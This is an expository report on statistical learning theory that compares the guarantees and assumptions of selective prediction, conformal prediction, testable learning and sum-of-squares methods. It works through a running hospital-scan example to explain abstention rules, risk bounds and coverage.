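# Selective prediction, conformal prediction, testable learning and sum-of-squares methods: how their guarantees and assumptions compare

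## What problem do these methods address, and what terms do they share?

Selective prediction, conformal prediction, testable learning and sum-of-squares methods are four areas of theory in statistics and machine learning that give guarantees about what a program has learned from data. Selective prediction lets a model leave some questions unanswered. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. Testable learning checks the data before anyone relies on a model trained on them. Sum-of-squares methods search for algebraic proofs about data, including data that someone has partly corrupted. The four areas developed largely separately. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces the option of not answering to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. The first textbook on conformal prediction appeared in 2005, and *Testing distributional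 assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) proposed the model that became testable learning.

Suppose a hospital has a program that sorts lung scans into normal and abnormal, and it gets 2% of them wrong. The hospital should expect about 20 mistakes in 1,000 scans, but the error rate doesn't show which scans are wrong. A doctor would have to reread all 1,000 to find the mistakes, so the program would save no work.

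The 2% is also an average over scans like those the hospital used to measure it. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because its training data contained none. A deliberate opponent can raise the error rate even further. A spammer who finds one explicit image that a detector misses can send it repeatedly, and the error rate on the images received can then approach 100%, even though the detector is as accurate as before on ordinary images.

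AI safety researchers have a further reason to want predictors that flag their own unreliable outputs. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, concerns high-stakes settings where good average performance is not enough because a single mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* attributes many, but not all, safety failures to differences between training and deployment. It proposes that AI systems detect such differences and then ask for help or act cautiously. For example, a coffee-making robot trained only on uncluttered counters cannot work out from its training whether breaking a vase is bad.

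### Terms for the data and the learner

An input is whatever the model receives, such as a scan. A label is the correct answer for that input, here "normal" or "abnormal", which theorists usually write as 0 and 1. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every input, and a learner is an algorithm that uses examples to pick a classifier. The learner picks from a set of functions called the hypothesis class, and each function in it is a hypothesis. For example, suppose the input is the level of one protein in a patient's blood, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each hypothesis labels a patient "abnormal" if the level is at or above some cutoff t. These hypotheses form the class of thresholds, which is very simple but infinite, because there is one hypothesis for every t.

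The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures that simplicity. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A single patient with a reading of 0.5 can get either label, because a cutoff of 0.4 flags the patient and a cutoff of 0.6 does not. But if two patients have readings of 0.3 and 0.7, no cutoff flags the lower reading without also flagging the higher one, and the same is true of any other pair. If each hypothesis instead flags the readings inside some interval, the class has VC dimension 2. Intervals can label two different readings in all four ways, but with three readings, no interval can flag the outer two without also flagging the middle one.

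The number of examples a learner needs depends on the VC dimension d of its function class, not on how many functions the class contains. In the simplest case, training and test inputs come from the same distribution and some function in the class is exactly right. The error after n examples then shrinks roughly as d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

The training distribution P generates the training inputs, and the test distribution Q generates the inputs the model later receives. For example, P might describe the scans taken at one hospital in 2018 and Q the scans taken there in 2020. Classical learning theory mostly assumes Q equals P.

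It also usually assumes independent draws, meaning that no draw carries information about any other. A clerk who picks a scan at random from an archive, notes it and puts it back before picking again is drawing independently. If the clerk does not put the scan back, the draws are no longer independent, because that scan cannot come up again. But every order in which the picked scans might have appeared is still equally likely. This weaker property is called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if applying any fixed permutation to them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

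Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable variables need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two variables that each take the value 0 or 1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8, and the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the variables are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the second is 1 with probability 1/2 overall but 3/4 when the first is 0. Exchangeability does rule out trends. If a scanner's images get steadily darker over the years, the latest image is more likely than the others to be the darkest. Among ten distinct exchangeable numbers, by contrast, the last has exactly a one in ten chance of being the largest, and conformal prediction relies on this property of ranks.

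If Q differs from P, a test input is no longer exchangeable with the training inputs. Covariate shift is the case where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of labels to inputs stays the same. The COVID-19 scans fit this description if we assume that an abnormal scan is abnormal whenever someone took it. A change in the law on explicit images would not fit, because the same image could be legal at training time and illegal at test time. Goldwasser and colleagues do not address such changes in the labelling rule.

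The remaining two terms, realizable and agnostic, describe how well the hypothesis class fits the problem. A problem is realizable if some function in the class fits the labels perfectly. For example, if a disease occurs exactly when the protein level is at least 0.62, a threshold of 0.62 classifies every patient correctly. The agnostic setting does not require such a function to exist. The records may contain mistakes, or the disease may depend on something besides the protein, so even the best threshold might err on 3% of patients. The learner's error is then compared with that of the best threshold. If it must be within 1 percentage point of the best, the learner succeeds with an error of at most 4%.

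Rubinfeld and Vasilyan motivate agnostic learning with an adversary who has corrupted an unknown fraction of the labels. Agnostic learning can be much harder than realizable learning. The fast agnostic algorithms that exist for high-dimensional inputs tend to rely on strong assumptions about the inputs, such as that they follow a Gaussian distribution. Researchers developed testable learning because they worried that these assumptions might be false.

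When there are two distributions, the agnostic setting needs one more quantity, because the threshold that is best on P may do badly on Q. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) uses λ, the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any single function in the class achieves. If one threshold errs on 2% of the training population and 3% of the test population, and no other threshold has a smaller total, λ is 5%. When λ is large, no function in the class does well on both populations, so good performance on P is a poor guide to performance on Q.

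### What each method outputs, and what it can refuse

For each input, a selective classifier outputs either a label or an abstention. A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels, such as "bronchitis or pneumonia", that contains the true label with a stated probability. In testable learning, a tester-learner pair accepts or rejects the data and, if it accepts, outputs a hypothesis. A sum-of-squares method outputs an estimate, such as an average computed from records that may include forgeries, along with a proof that the moments of the data are bounded.

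A moment is the average of a power of the measurements, such as x² or x⁴, and an upper bound on a high moment limits how many measurements can lie far from zero. A sum-of-squares proof of such a bound shows that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)².

All four methods can reject something, but what they reject differs. A selective classifier abstains on individual inputs. A conformal predictor excludes individual labels and returns a set of those that remain. On a hard scan, the set may contain every label, which is uninformative but isn't formally an abstention. A tester rejects a whole data set. A sum-of-squares method in effect does the same when its search finds no proof of the bound, since the bound concerns the data as a whole.

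Suppose that 30 of the hospital's 1,000 new scans come from an unfamiliar machine. A selective classifier could abstain on those 30 and label the other 970, whereas a tester applied to the new scans might reject all 1,000. Goel, Shetty and colleagues study both kinds of refusal under distribution shift. In PQ learning, named after the two distributions, the classifier abstains on individual test inputs. In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, the algorithm may reject the entire test distribution when it detects a shift, and earlier TDS algorithms could reject it even when the shift was tiny. The original form of testable learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and it checks whether the training set has the properties that the learner relies on.

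The levels are related. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, treat each decision whether to abstain as a small test. A tester-learner pair must satisfy soundness, which means that acceptance implies a good hypothesis, and completeness, which means that the tester accepts data from the assumed distribution. For single inputs, soundness means few mistakes on the inputs that the learner answers, and completeness means few abstentions on ordinary inputs.

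Papers use different terms for refusal. Goldwasser and colleagues, for instance, write that a classifier "rejects" an input when it gives no answer. In this report, a method "abstains" on a single input and "rejects" only a whole data set or test distribution.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" is even easier to misread, because it has two standard meanings and both are percentages that people like to see high. In conformal prediction, coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. In selective prediction, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines it as the probability that the classifier does not abstain, whether or not its answers are right. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses the word in both senses.

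Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, reports the two quantities side by side. The task is to sort requests to a personal AI agent by intent, so that the agent can reuse a stored response when the classifier is confident enough and call a large language model when it isn't. On a data set called MASSIVE, with eight intents, the results were these:

| Tolerated error α | Share of prediction sets with the true intent | Share of requests answered |
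|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.8% | 51.5% |
| 0.10 | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| 0.15 | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.20 | 81.2% | 100.0% |

Both columns are labeled "coverage" in the original, but they measure different things and move in opposite directions as α rises. A higher α allows the prediction sets to miss the true intent more often, so the share of sets that contain it falls. It also allows the selective classifier to make more mistakes, so the share of requests it answers rises. The selective classifier's 94.0% therefore doesn't show that it did better than the prediction sets, with their 90.4%.

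The average set sizes in Basu's preprint are hard to accept. They grow from 1.15 labels at α = 0.01 to 2.32 at α = 0.20, but they should shrink, because the method keeps every label whose score lies below a cutoff, and a higher α can only lower that cutoff. The coverage figures do match the theory.

In what follows, coverage always has the conformal meaning, and the share of inputs on which a selective classifier answers is its answer rate.

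The selective risk is the error rate among the inputs that the classifier answers. Basu and Goldwasser et al. instead bound the share of all inputs that the classifier both answers and gets wrong. Dividing that share by the answer rate gives the selective risk. At α = 0.10, Basu reports a risk of 6.3% and an answer rate of 94%, which gives a selective risk of about 6.7%. The two measures are close here, but they differ much more when a classifier seldom answers. If it answers 10% of its inputs and gets half of those wrong, it answers only 5% of all inputs incorrectly but has a selective risk of 50%.

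## How does a selective classifier decide when not to answer?

A selective classifier is a pair of functions (f, g). The classifier f has a label ready for every input x, and the selection function g determines whether to release it. If g(x) = 1, the output is f(x), and if g(x) = 0, the classifier abstains. In this notation, the answer rate is Pr[g(x) = 1] and the selective risk is

R(f, g) = Pr[f(x) is wrong and g(x) = 1] / Pr[g(x) = 1].

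Suppose g withholds the program's answers on 100 of the hospital's 1,000 scans, and these include 14 of its 20 mistakes. The answer rate is 90% and the selective risk is 6/900, or about 0.7%. If g had withheld 100 answers at random, they would have included about two mistakes, and the selective risk would have stayed at about 2%. Abstaining lowers the selective risk only if g withholds wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

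### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow found the best possible g when the penalty for abstaining is known. An error has a penalty of 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention c. If asking a doctor for a reading is a tenth as bad as a wrong label, c is 0.1.

Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when the probability of the most likely label, p_max, is below 1 − c, where c is the loss for abstaining, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a correct answer has a loss of 0. For a given input, answering j has an expected loss of 1 − p_j, where p_j is the probability that j is the true label. The best answer is therefore the most probable label, with an expected loss of 1 − p_max. Abstaining has a lower loss exactly when c < 1 − p_max, and the two options are tied when c = 1 − p_max. Since the average loss over all inputs is the average of these expected losses, choosing the option with the lower loss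 for each input also minimizes the overall average.

With c = 0.1, the hospital's program should label a scan only if one label is at least 90% probable. If there are two labels and c is 0.5 or more, it should never abstain, because one label always has a probability of at least 50%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost vary with the input by replacing c with a function c(x).

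The rule needs the true class probabilities, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice. Slightly less exact knowledge would be enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2, top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. But a model that estimates 0.95 when the true probability is 0.7 will still answer when it should abstain.

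The cost c is also hard to set. For an autopilot, it would be the cost of disengaging as a fraction of the cost of a driving error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's model with two others that don't need c. One fixes a tolerable selective risk and maximizes the answer rate, and the other fixes the answer rate and minimizes the selective risk. They prove that in all three models, the best g answers when r(x), the probability that f errs on x, is below some cutoff and abstains when it is above.

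Suppose a classifier answers some inputs with r(x) = 10% and abstains on equally many with r(x) = 5%. Swapping the two groups would lower the selective risk without changing the answer rate, so the original choice was not optimal for that answer rate.

The cutoff on r(x) differs from the tolerated selective risk, because selective risk is an average over the answered inputs and can be low even when one group of them has a much higher error rate. Suppose f errs on 1% of easy scans, which make up nine tenths of the total, and on 11% of hard scans, which make up the rest. The overall error rate is 2%, so a hospital that tolerates a selective risk of 2% can let f answer every scan, including the hard ones. If the error rate on hard scans were 20%, the best policy would be to answer all the easy scans and a random half of the hard ones, which again gives a selective risk of 2%.

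### How to set a threshold from held-out data

Without the true probabilities, g has to rely on a confidence score, a number the model attaches to each answer. The classifier answers when the score is at least some threshold θ. For a neural network, the usual score is the softmax response. The network's last layer produces one positive number for each label, with the numbers summing to 1, and the softmax response is the largest of them.

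A threshold uses only the order of the confidence scores. If the scores rank inputs correctly from least to most likely to be wrong, some threshold reproduces the optimal rule, even if the scores are badly off as probabilities. A faulty ranking is harder to repair. Rescaling can calibrate the scores, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right. But a rescaling that preserves the order cannot move a wrong answer with a score of 0.99 below a right answer with a score of 0.8. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, splits the gap between a selective classifier and an ideal one into five sources of error, and uses this to explain why calibration alone cannot fix a faulty ranking.

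The choice of score can greatly affect the selective risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* compares the softmax response with a score that measures how much the network's output varies over many runs, with random units switched off in each run. When both classifiers answered 60% of the inputs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the selective risk was about 10% with the softmax response and more than 20% with the other score.

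Whatever the score, the hospital wants to know what selective risk a given threshold leads to. It can find out from held-out scans, which have known labels and played no part in training. Suppose the hospital fixed θ in advance, and the program answers 500 of the held-out scans and gets 5 wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but the true selective risk could well be higher, because 5 errors might be a lucky draw. To allow for luck, find the error rate b at which 5 or fewer errors in 500 answers would have a probability of only 5%:

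Σ_{j=0}^{5} C(500, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^{500−j} = 0.05.

The solution is about 2.1%. At that rate, the expected number of errors is 10.5, and the chance of 5 or fewer is one in twenty. The hospital can state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most 2.1%, but not that it is at most 1%. The 95% refers to the draw of the held-out scans. If many hospitals followed this procedure, at most about one in twenty would get a bound below its true selective risk.

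No other bound based on the same count can be tighter in general. Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut, gives about 6.5% for the same data. Even with 0 errors in 500 answers, the upper bound is 0.6%. To certify a selective risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the hospital would need at least 299 held-out answers, even if all of them were correct.

This assumes that the hospital chose θ without looking at the held-out labels. In practice it would try several thresholds and keep the one with the best result, and that result is more likely than the others to be partly due to luck. If each of ten bounds has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails may be as high as 50%. The standard remedy is to give each bound a 0.5% chance of failing, so that the chance of any failing is at most 5%. With 5 errors in 500 answers, this raises the upper bound from 2.1% to about 2.8%.

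Geifman and El-Yaniv build this correction into a search. Their algorithm sorts m held-out examples by confidence and tests the middle confidence value as the threshold. If the bound is below the target risk, the algorithm tries a lower threshold, which means more answers. Otherwise it tries a higher one. The search takes about log₂ m steps, or ten for 1,000 examples, and the algorithm divides the permitted failure probability equally among them.

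Their proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap. It treats the tested thresholds as fixed, but the algorithm takes them from the held-out data and picks each one based on the previous results. The hospital can avoid this problem by listing ten thresholds before it looks at the data and applying the same correction. Alternatively, it can choose θ on one half of the held-out data and compute the bound on the other half, which requires no correction.

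The bounds held in experiments with a 99.9% confidence target when tested on images that the search had not used. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

| Data set and network | Target selective risk | Share of images answered | Measured selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
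| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |

How many images a classifier must leave unanswered to reach a low risk depends on the task. The CIFAR-10 network classified about 93.5% of images correctly without abstaining, and it could reach an error rate below 1% on the rest by abstaining on about a fifth of them. On CIFAR-100, a target of 2% required abstaining on almost four fifths of the images. The bound on the risk is valid for any score, but a poor score leads to few answers or to a bound well above the target.

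The method makes no assumption about how the network works. It does assume that the held-out inputs and the test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. If a new scanner produces images to which the network gives high scores and wrong labels, the 2.1% means nothing for those images. (A later section takes up abstention when Q differs from P.)

### Answering only when every consistent hypothesis agrees

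An older and stricter approach tolerates no errors. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, considered programs that can output "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces is never wrong when it outputs "Yes" or "No". A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this standard, so they also require the program to be useful, meaning that with high probability over the training examples, it outputs "I don't know" on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.

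One example is the definition of a dependent in American tax law. A teacher breaks the definition into simple parts, such as "is under 19 or in college", and the algorithm learns them one at a time. For each part, it keeps a list of all the formulas that fit the examples so far, and it treats the part's value as known only if all of them agree. The resulting program may be unable to classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, but it won't misclassify her.

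El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the same idea for general hypothesis classes. The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit every example so far, and the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two of those hypotheses disagree. The learner abstains inside this region and answers everywhere else. If the problem is realizable, the true function fits all the examples and so belongs to the version space. Any answer that all hypotheses in the version space agree on is therefore correct, so the selective risk is zero.

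No learner that guarantees zero risk can answer more often than one that abstains only in the disagreement region. Suppose another learner answers 1 on an input x₀ in that region. Some hypothesis fits all the data but labels x₀ as 0. If that hypothesis were the true function, the learner could have seen the same examples and would have been wrong on x₀, so it cannot guarantee zero risk.

The strategy is also practical for some hypothesis classes. To test whether a new input lies in the disagreement region, the classifier adds it to the examples with the label 0, then with the label 1, and checks each time whether any hypothesis still fits. The input is in the region if both labels allow a fit. For linear classifiers, each check tests whether a flat boundary can separate two sets of points, which a computer can do quickly.

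How often does the learner abstain? For a finite class F, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over m examples, the share of inputs on which it abstains is at most

(|F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof starts with any set of hypotheses whose members disagree with one another on more than a share ε of inputs. This set can be the version space only if all m examples fell outside its disagreement region, since an example inside the region would have eliminated at least one member. This happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). There are at most 2^|F| such sets, so the probability that any of them is the version space is at most 2^|F| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

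With 100 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the learner abstains on at most 0.72% of inputs. Under the same conditions, an ordinary learner that always answers is wrong on at most about 0.08%, because its bound contains ln |F| instead of |F|, the number of hypotheses. For some classes the larger term is unavoidable, up to a constant factor. One example is a class in which each hypothesis flags exactly one patient in a population. Each unflagged patient the learner sees eliminates only one hypothesis, and any patient it has not seen could be the flagged one.

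### Thresholds on a line

The bound is useless for infinite classes, but the learner can still do well on some of them. In the protein test, the true rule flags every reading at or above an unknown cutoff t. After n labeled readings, let a be the highest normal reading and b the lowest abnormal one. Every cutoff above a and up to b fits the data, so the disagreement region is the gap between a and b. The label of any new reading outside this gap is certain.

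If the fresh reading falls in the gap, then among all n + 1 readings (the n earlier ones and the fresh one) it is either the highest below t or the lowest at or above t. At most two readings fit this description. If the readings are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the fresh one, so the fresh reading falls in the gap with probability at most 2/(n + 1). The argument works for every distribution of readings and every t.

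Suppose patients arrive one at a time and the learner sees each patient's true label afterwards, even when it abstained. Summing the abstention probabilities over T patients gives an expected total of about 2 ln T abstentions. For 1,000 patients, that is about 14 expected abstentions and no errors. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues state the same total, 2 log T. They bound the probability of abstaining in a single round by 1/n, but the argument gives 2/(n + 1), which is also the bound needed for their total.

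### The star number

Thresholds work well because very few readings can have a label that the labels of the other readings don't determine. The star number, which makes this precise, was introduced by Hanneke and Yang (2014) in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* to study learners that choose which examples to have labeled. One standard such learner requests a label exactly when the input lies in the disagreement region, so it requests labels as often as the perfect selective classifier abstains.

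The star number of a class is the largest s for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_s and hypotheses h₀, h₁, …, h_s in the class such that, for each i ≥ 1, x_i is the only one of these inputs that h_i and h₀ label differently. Thresholds have star number 2. If the readings are 0.4 and 0.6 and h₀ has its cutoff at 0.5, moving the cutoff to 0.3 changes only the label of 0.4, and moving it to 0.7 changes only the label of 0.6. With three readings, at least two are on the same side of the cutoff, and the label of the farther one cannot change unless the label of the nearer one also changes.

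The argument for thresholds carries over to any class with a finite star number s. Take the n earlier inputs together with the fresh one, and let h₀ be the true function. If the other n labels do not determine the label of some input x_i, then some hypothesis h_i agrees with h₀ on the other inputs and differs from it on x_i. The inputs with this property fit the definition of the star number, so there are at most s of them. By exchangeability, the fresh input is one of them with probability at most s/(n + 1). Over T rounds, the learner abstains at most about s ln T times. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) also connects the star number to the smallest subset of the examples that determines the whole disagreement region. This subset can be small, and its largest possible size is s.

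The star number is infinite even for intervals, whose VC dimension is only 2. For any number of distinct readings, let h₀ be an interval that contains none of them. Each reading lies in a small interval that contains no other reading, and the labels this interval gives differ from h₀'s only on that reading.

As a result, the learner may almost never answer. Suppose the disease occurs only when the protein level lies in a narrow range that almost no patient falls into. After a million normal readings, the range could still lie between any two of them, so the learner has to abstain on every patient with a new reading until it sees its first abnormal one. If one patient in ten million is abnormal, it will abstain on practically everybody, even though a classifier that always answered "normal" would almost never be wrong.

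Linear classifiers can do even worse. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two circular arcs that bulge toward each other, with one label on each arc. Any new point on an arc lies beyond the straight lines connecting the points already seen, so a straight boundary can separate it from the others on its arc and still fit every example. The learner's answer rate is therefore zero, no matter how many examples it has. This is a worst case, but if the inputs come from a mixture of finitely many Gaussian distributions, the answer rate approaches 100% as examples accumulate. For classes like these, a learner can guarantee a useful answer rate on every distribution only if it accepts some risk of error. The section on inputs inserted one at a time describes such learners.

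If the true function is in the class, every answer is right, whatever the distribution of inputs and even if an opponent picks them. Exchangeability affects only the number of abstentions. The zero-error guarantee does depend on realizability, though, and one wrong label can break it. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.62, the highest normal reading so far is 0.48, and a clerk records a healthy patient with a reading of 0.50 as abnormal. Every cutoff that fits the data now lies between 0.48 and 0.50, so the learner will label a healthy patient with a reading of 0.55 as abnormal rather than abstain. Once it receives that patient's true label, no cutoff fits the data.

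Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extend the approach to problems where no hypothesis is perfect. Their learner aims to match the best hypothesis in the class on the inputs it answers. The share of inputs it abstains on shrinks as the data grow, under a technical condition on how the errors of the hypotheses compare with those of the best one. This guarantee is weaker because the learner repeats any mistakes the best threshold makes on the patients it classifies. Finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors on noisy data is also computationally hard, so Wiener and El-Yaniv use an approximation in practice.

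## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

Conformal prediction also uses held-out labeled examples, called the calibration set, but to decide which labels to include in a set rather than when to abstain. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model.

Suppose the hospital replaces its two-way classifier with a model that gives each scan a probability for each of five diagnoses: normal, bronchitis, pneumonia, tuberculosis and tumor. Split conformal prediction then has four steps:

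1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y looks wrong for input x. The hospital can use 1 minus the model's probability for y.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples with its true label.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the cutoff q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, output every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

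With 99 calibration scans and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns 97% to "normal" for a scan, the set contains only that label. If it assigns 55% to pneumonia, 30% to bronchitis and 5% to each of the others, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis. With fewer than nine calibration scans, k is larger than n, so the cutoff is infinite and every scan gets all five labels.

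The same steps work for numerical predictions. If the score is the distance between the prediction and the true value, the output is an interval that extends q on either side of the prediction.

### Why the set contains the true label

Let S be the score of the new input with its true label. The set contains the true label exactly when S ≤ q, so coverage is the probability that S ≤ q. Because the hospital fixed the score function before it looked at the calibration set, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable.

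Assume for now that no two scores are equal. S is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, which means that S is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. Each rank from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely for S, so the coverage is

k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration scans, this is exactly 90/100. In general, coverage without ties exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1), and ties can only raise coverage.

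The proof also explains the n + 1 in the formula for k. With ten calibration scans, the formula gives k = 10 and a coverage of 10/11, or about 91%. Using the ninth smallest score instead would give a coverage of only 9/11, or about 82%, even though nine of the ten calibration scans score at or below that value.

The same exchangeability argument bounded the abstentions of the disagreement-based learner. Here it limits errors instead, and nothing limits the size of the sets.

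The proof makes no assumption about the model, so even a model that outputs random probabilities gets 90% coverage, though its sets would contain most of the labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score function the most important decision in using the method, because a poor score leads to large, uninformative sets. A doctor would need a separate argument to justify treating a set with one label as an answer and a larger set as an abstention, as a later section shows.

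### Coverage for one calibration set

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over the new scan and all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. In practice the hospital calibrates once and keeps the same cutoff for thousands of patients, so it cares more about training-conditional coverage, which is the coverage given the calibration set it has.

If the draws are independent and the scores are continuous, the share of the population scoring at or below each calibration score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of the hospital's cutoff is the 90th smallest of these 99 shares, so it has a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a coverage below 90%, and about 6% give a coverage below 85%. With 999 calibration scans, the standard deviation falls to just under 1 percentage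 point.

If the hospital wants 90% coverage with 95% confidence, it can use a higher cutoff. With 99 scans, the 95th smallest score is high enough. This cutoff gives less than 90% coverage only if at least 95 of the 99 scores fall in the lowest 90% of the population, which has a probability of about 2.5% by the binomial calculation in the previous section. The higher cutoff raises average coverage to 95%, so the prediction sets are larger than they would be at 90%.

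The guarantee for a single calibration set requires independent draws, whereas marginal coverage needs only exchangeability. It also depends on splitting the data. Full conformal prediction instead uses all labeled examples for both training and calibration, and retrains the model for each candidate label of the new input. It has the same marginal guarantee without setting data aside. But Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score function for which coverage is zero on a fraction of training sets close to α, however large those sets are. If hospitals each trained on their own data with such a score function and α = 0.1, about one in ten would get prediction sets that never contain the right diagnosis, and the rest would get sets that almost always do. The score function is contrived, and ordinary ones may behave well, but the general theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

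### Coverage for every input

Even if the hospital knew that its cutoff had exactly 90% coverage, the 10% of patients it missed could all be of the same kind. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which the model saw 90% of the examples during training and memorized them. A conformal predictor can reach 90% coverage by covering all of these examples and none of the new ones.

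Ideally, coverage would be input-conditional, meaning at least 90% for each input x separately. But if no single input value has positive probability, as with a continuous measurement, no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, credit this result to Vovk, to Lei and Wasserman, and to Barber and co-authors.

The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues adds a rare point to the distribution. Suppose a method has 90% coverage at every input under every distribution. For any distribution P, input x and label y, define a new distribution that produces (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from P. Under this new distribution, x has positive probability and its label is always y. The method must therefore include y in its set for x with a probability of at least 90%.

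But with probability at least 1 − nε, n examples from the new distribution contain no planted pair, and then they have the same distribution as n examples from P. So under P, the method also includes y in its set for x with probability at least 90% − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, this probability is at least 90%.

A method that guarantees 90% input-conditional coverage for every continuous distribution must include each label at least 90% of the time at every input. With five diagnoses, the average set therefore contains at least 4.5 of them, even for a scan that any doctor would recognize as normal. For numerical predictions, the interval is infinitely long at least 90% of the time. A method that ignored the data and output all labels 90% of the time and no labels otherwise would do just as well. The result also applies to easy distributions, so a method that gives narrow sets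 on an easy continuous distribution must lack input-conditional coverage on some other one.

### What group-conditional methods recover

The proof relies on inputs that the calibration set almost surely doesn't contain, but the calibration set can contain many examples from a group of inputs. If the hospital chooses its groups in advance, say by scanner model, it can compute a separate cutoff for each group from that group's calibration scans. The scores within a group are exchangeable, so the rank argument gives at least 90% coverage in every group.

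But each group needs enough data. If only seven of the 99 calibration scans show children, every child's prediction set contains all five labels. Groups can also depend on the label. With one cutoff for each diagnosis, at least 90% of pneumonia patients get a set that contains pneumonia, and likewise for the other diagnoses.

Separate cutoffs don't work directly if the groups overlap. A 70-year-old woman belongs to both the women and the patients over 65, and these groups may have different cutoffs. One solution, from Barber and co-authors, is to give her the more cautious set. Bairaktari and colleagues instead build on methods that add up one contribution to the cutoff for each group a patient belongs to. These methods choose the contributions by minimizing a loss. At α = 0.1, the loss adds 0.9 for each unit by which a calibration score exceeds its cutoff and 0.1 for each unit by which it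 falls short. Raising one group's contribution slightly lowers the loss at a rate of 0.9 for every uncovered member and raises it at a rate of 0.1 for every covered one. At the minimum these effects balance, so each group has about nine covered members for every uncovered one.

Their method also allows partial membership, for example when the hospital can only estimate a patient's ethnicity. Coverage in each group is approximate, and the error shrinks like one over the square root of the average number of calibration examples per group. This matches a lower bound by Areces and co-authors, so no method can improve the rate in general. As with separate cutoffs, the guarantee covers only the groups that someone listed.

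### Reweighting under covariate shift

Everything so far assumes that the new scan is exchangeable with the calibration scans. Suppose 90% of the calibration population is easy scans and 10% is hard ones, and the cutoff covers 95% of the easy scans and 45% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is then 90%. If a new clinic opens and half of the scans are hard, the same cutoff covers only 70% of scans overall.

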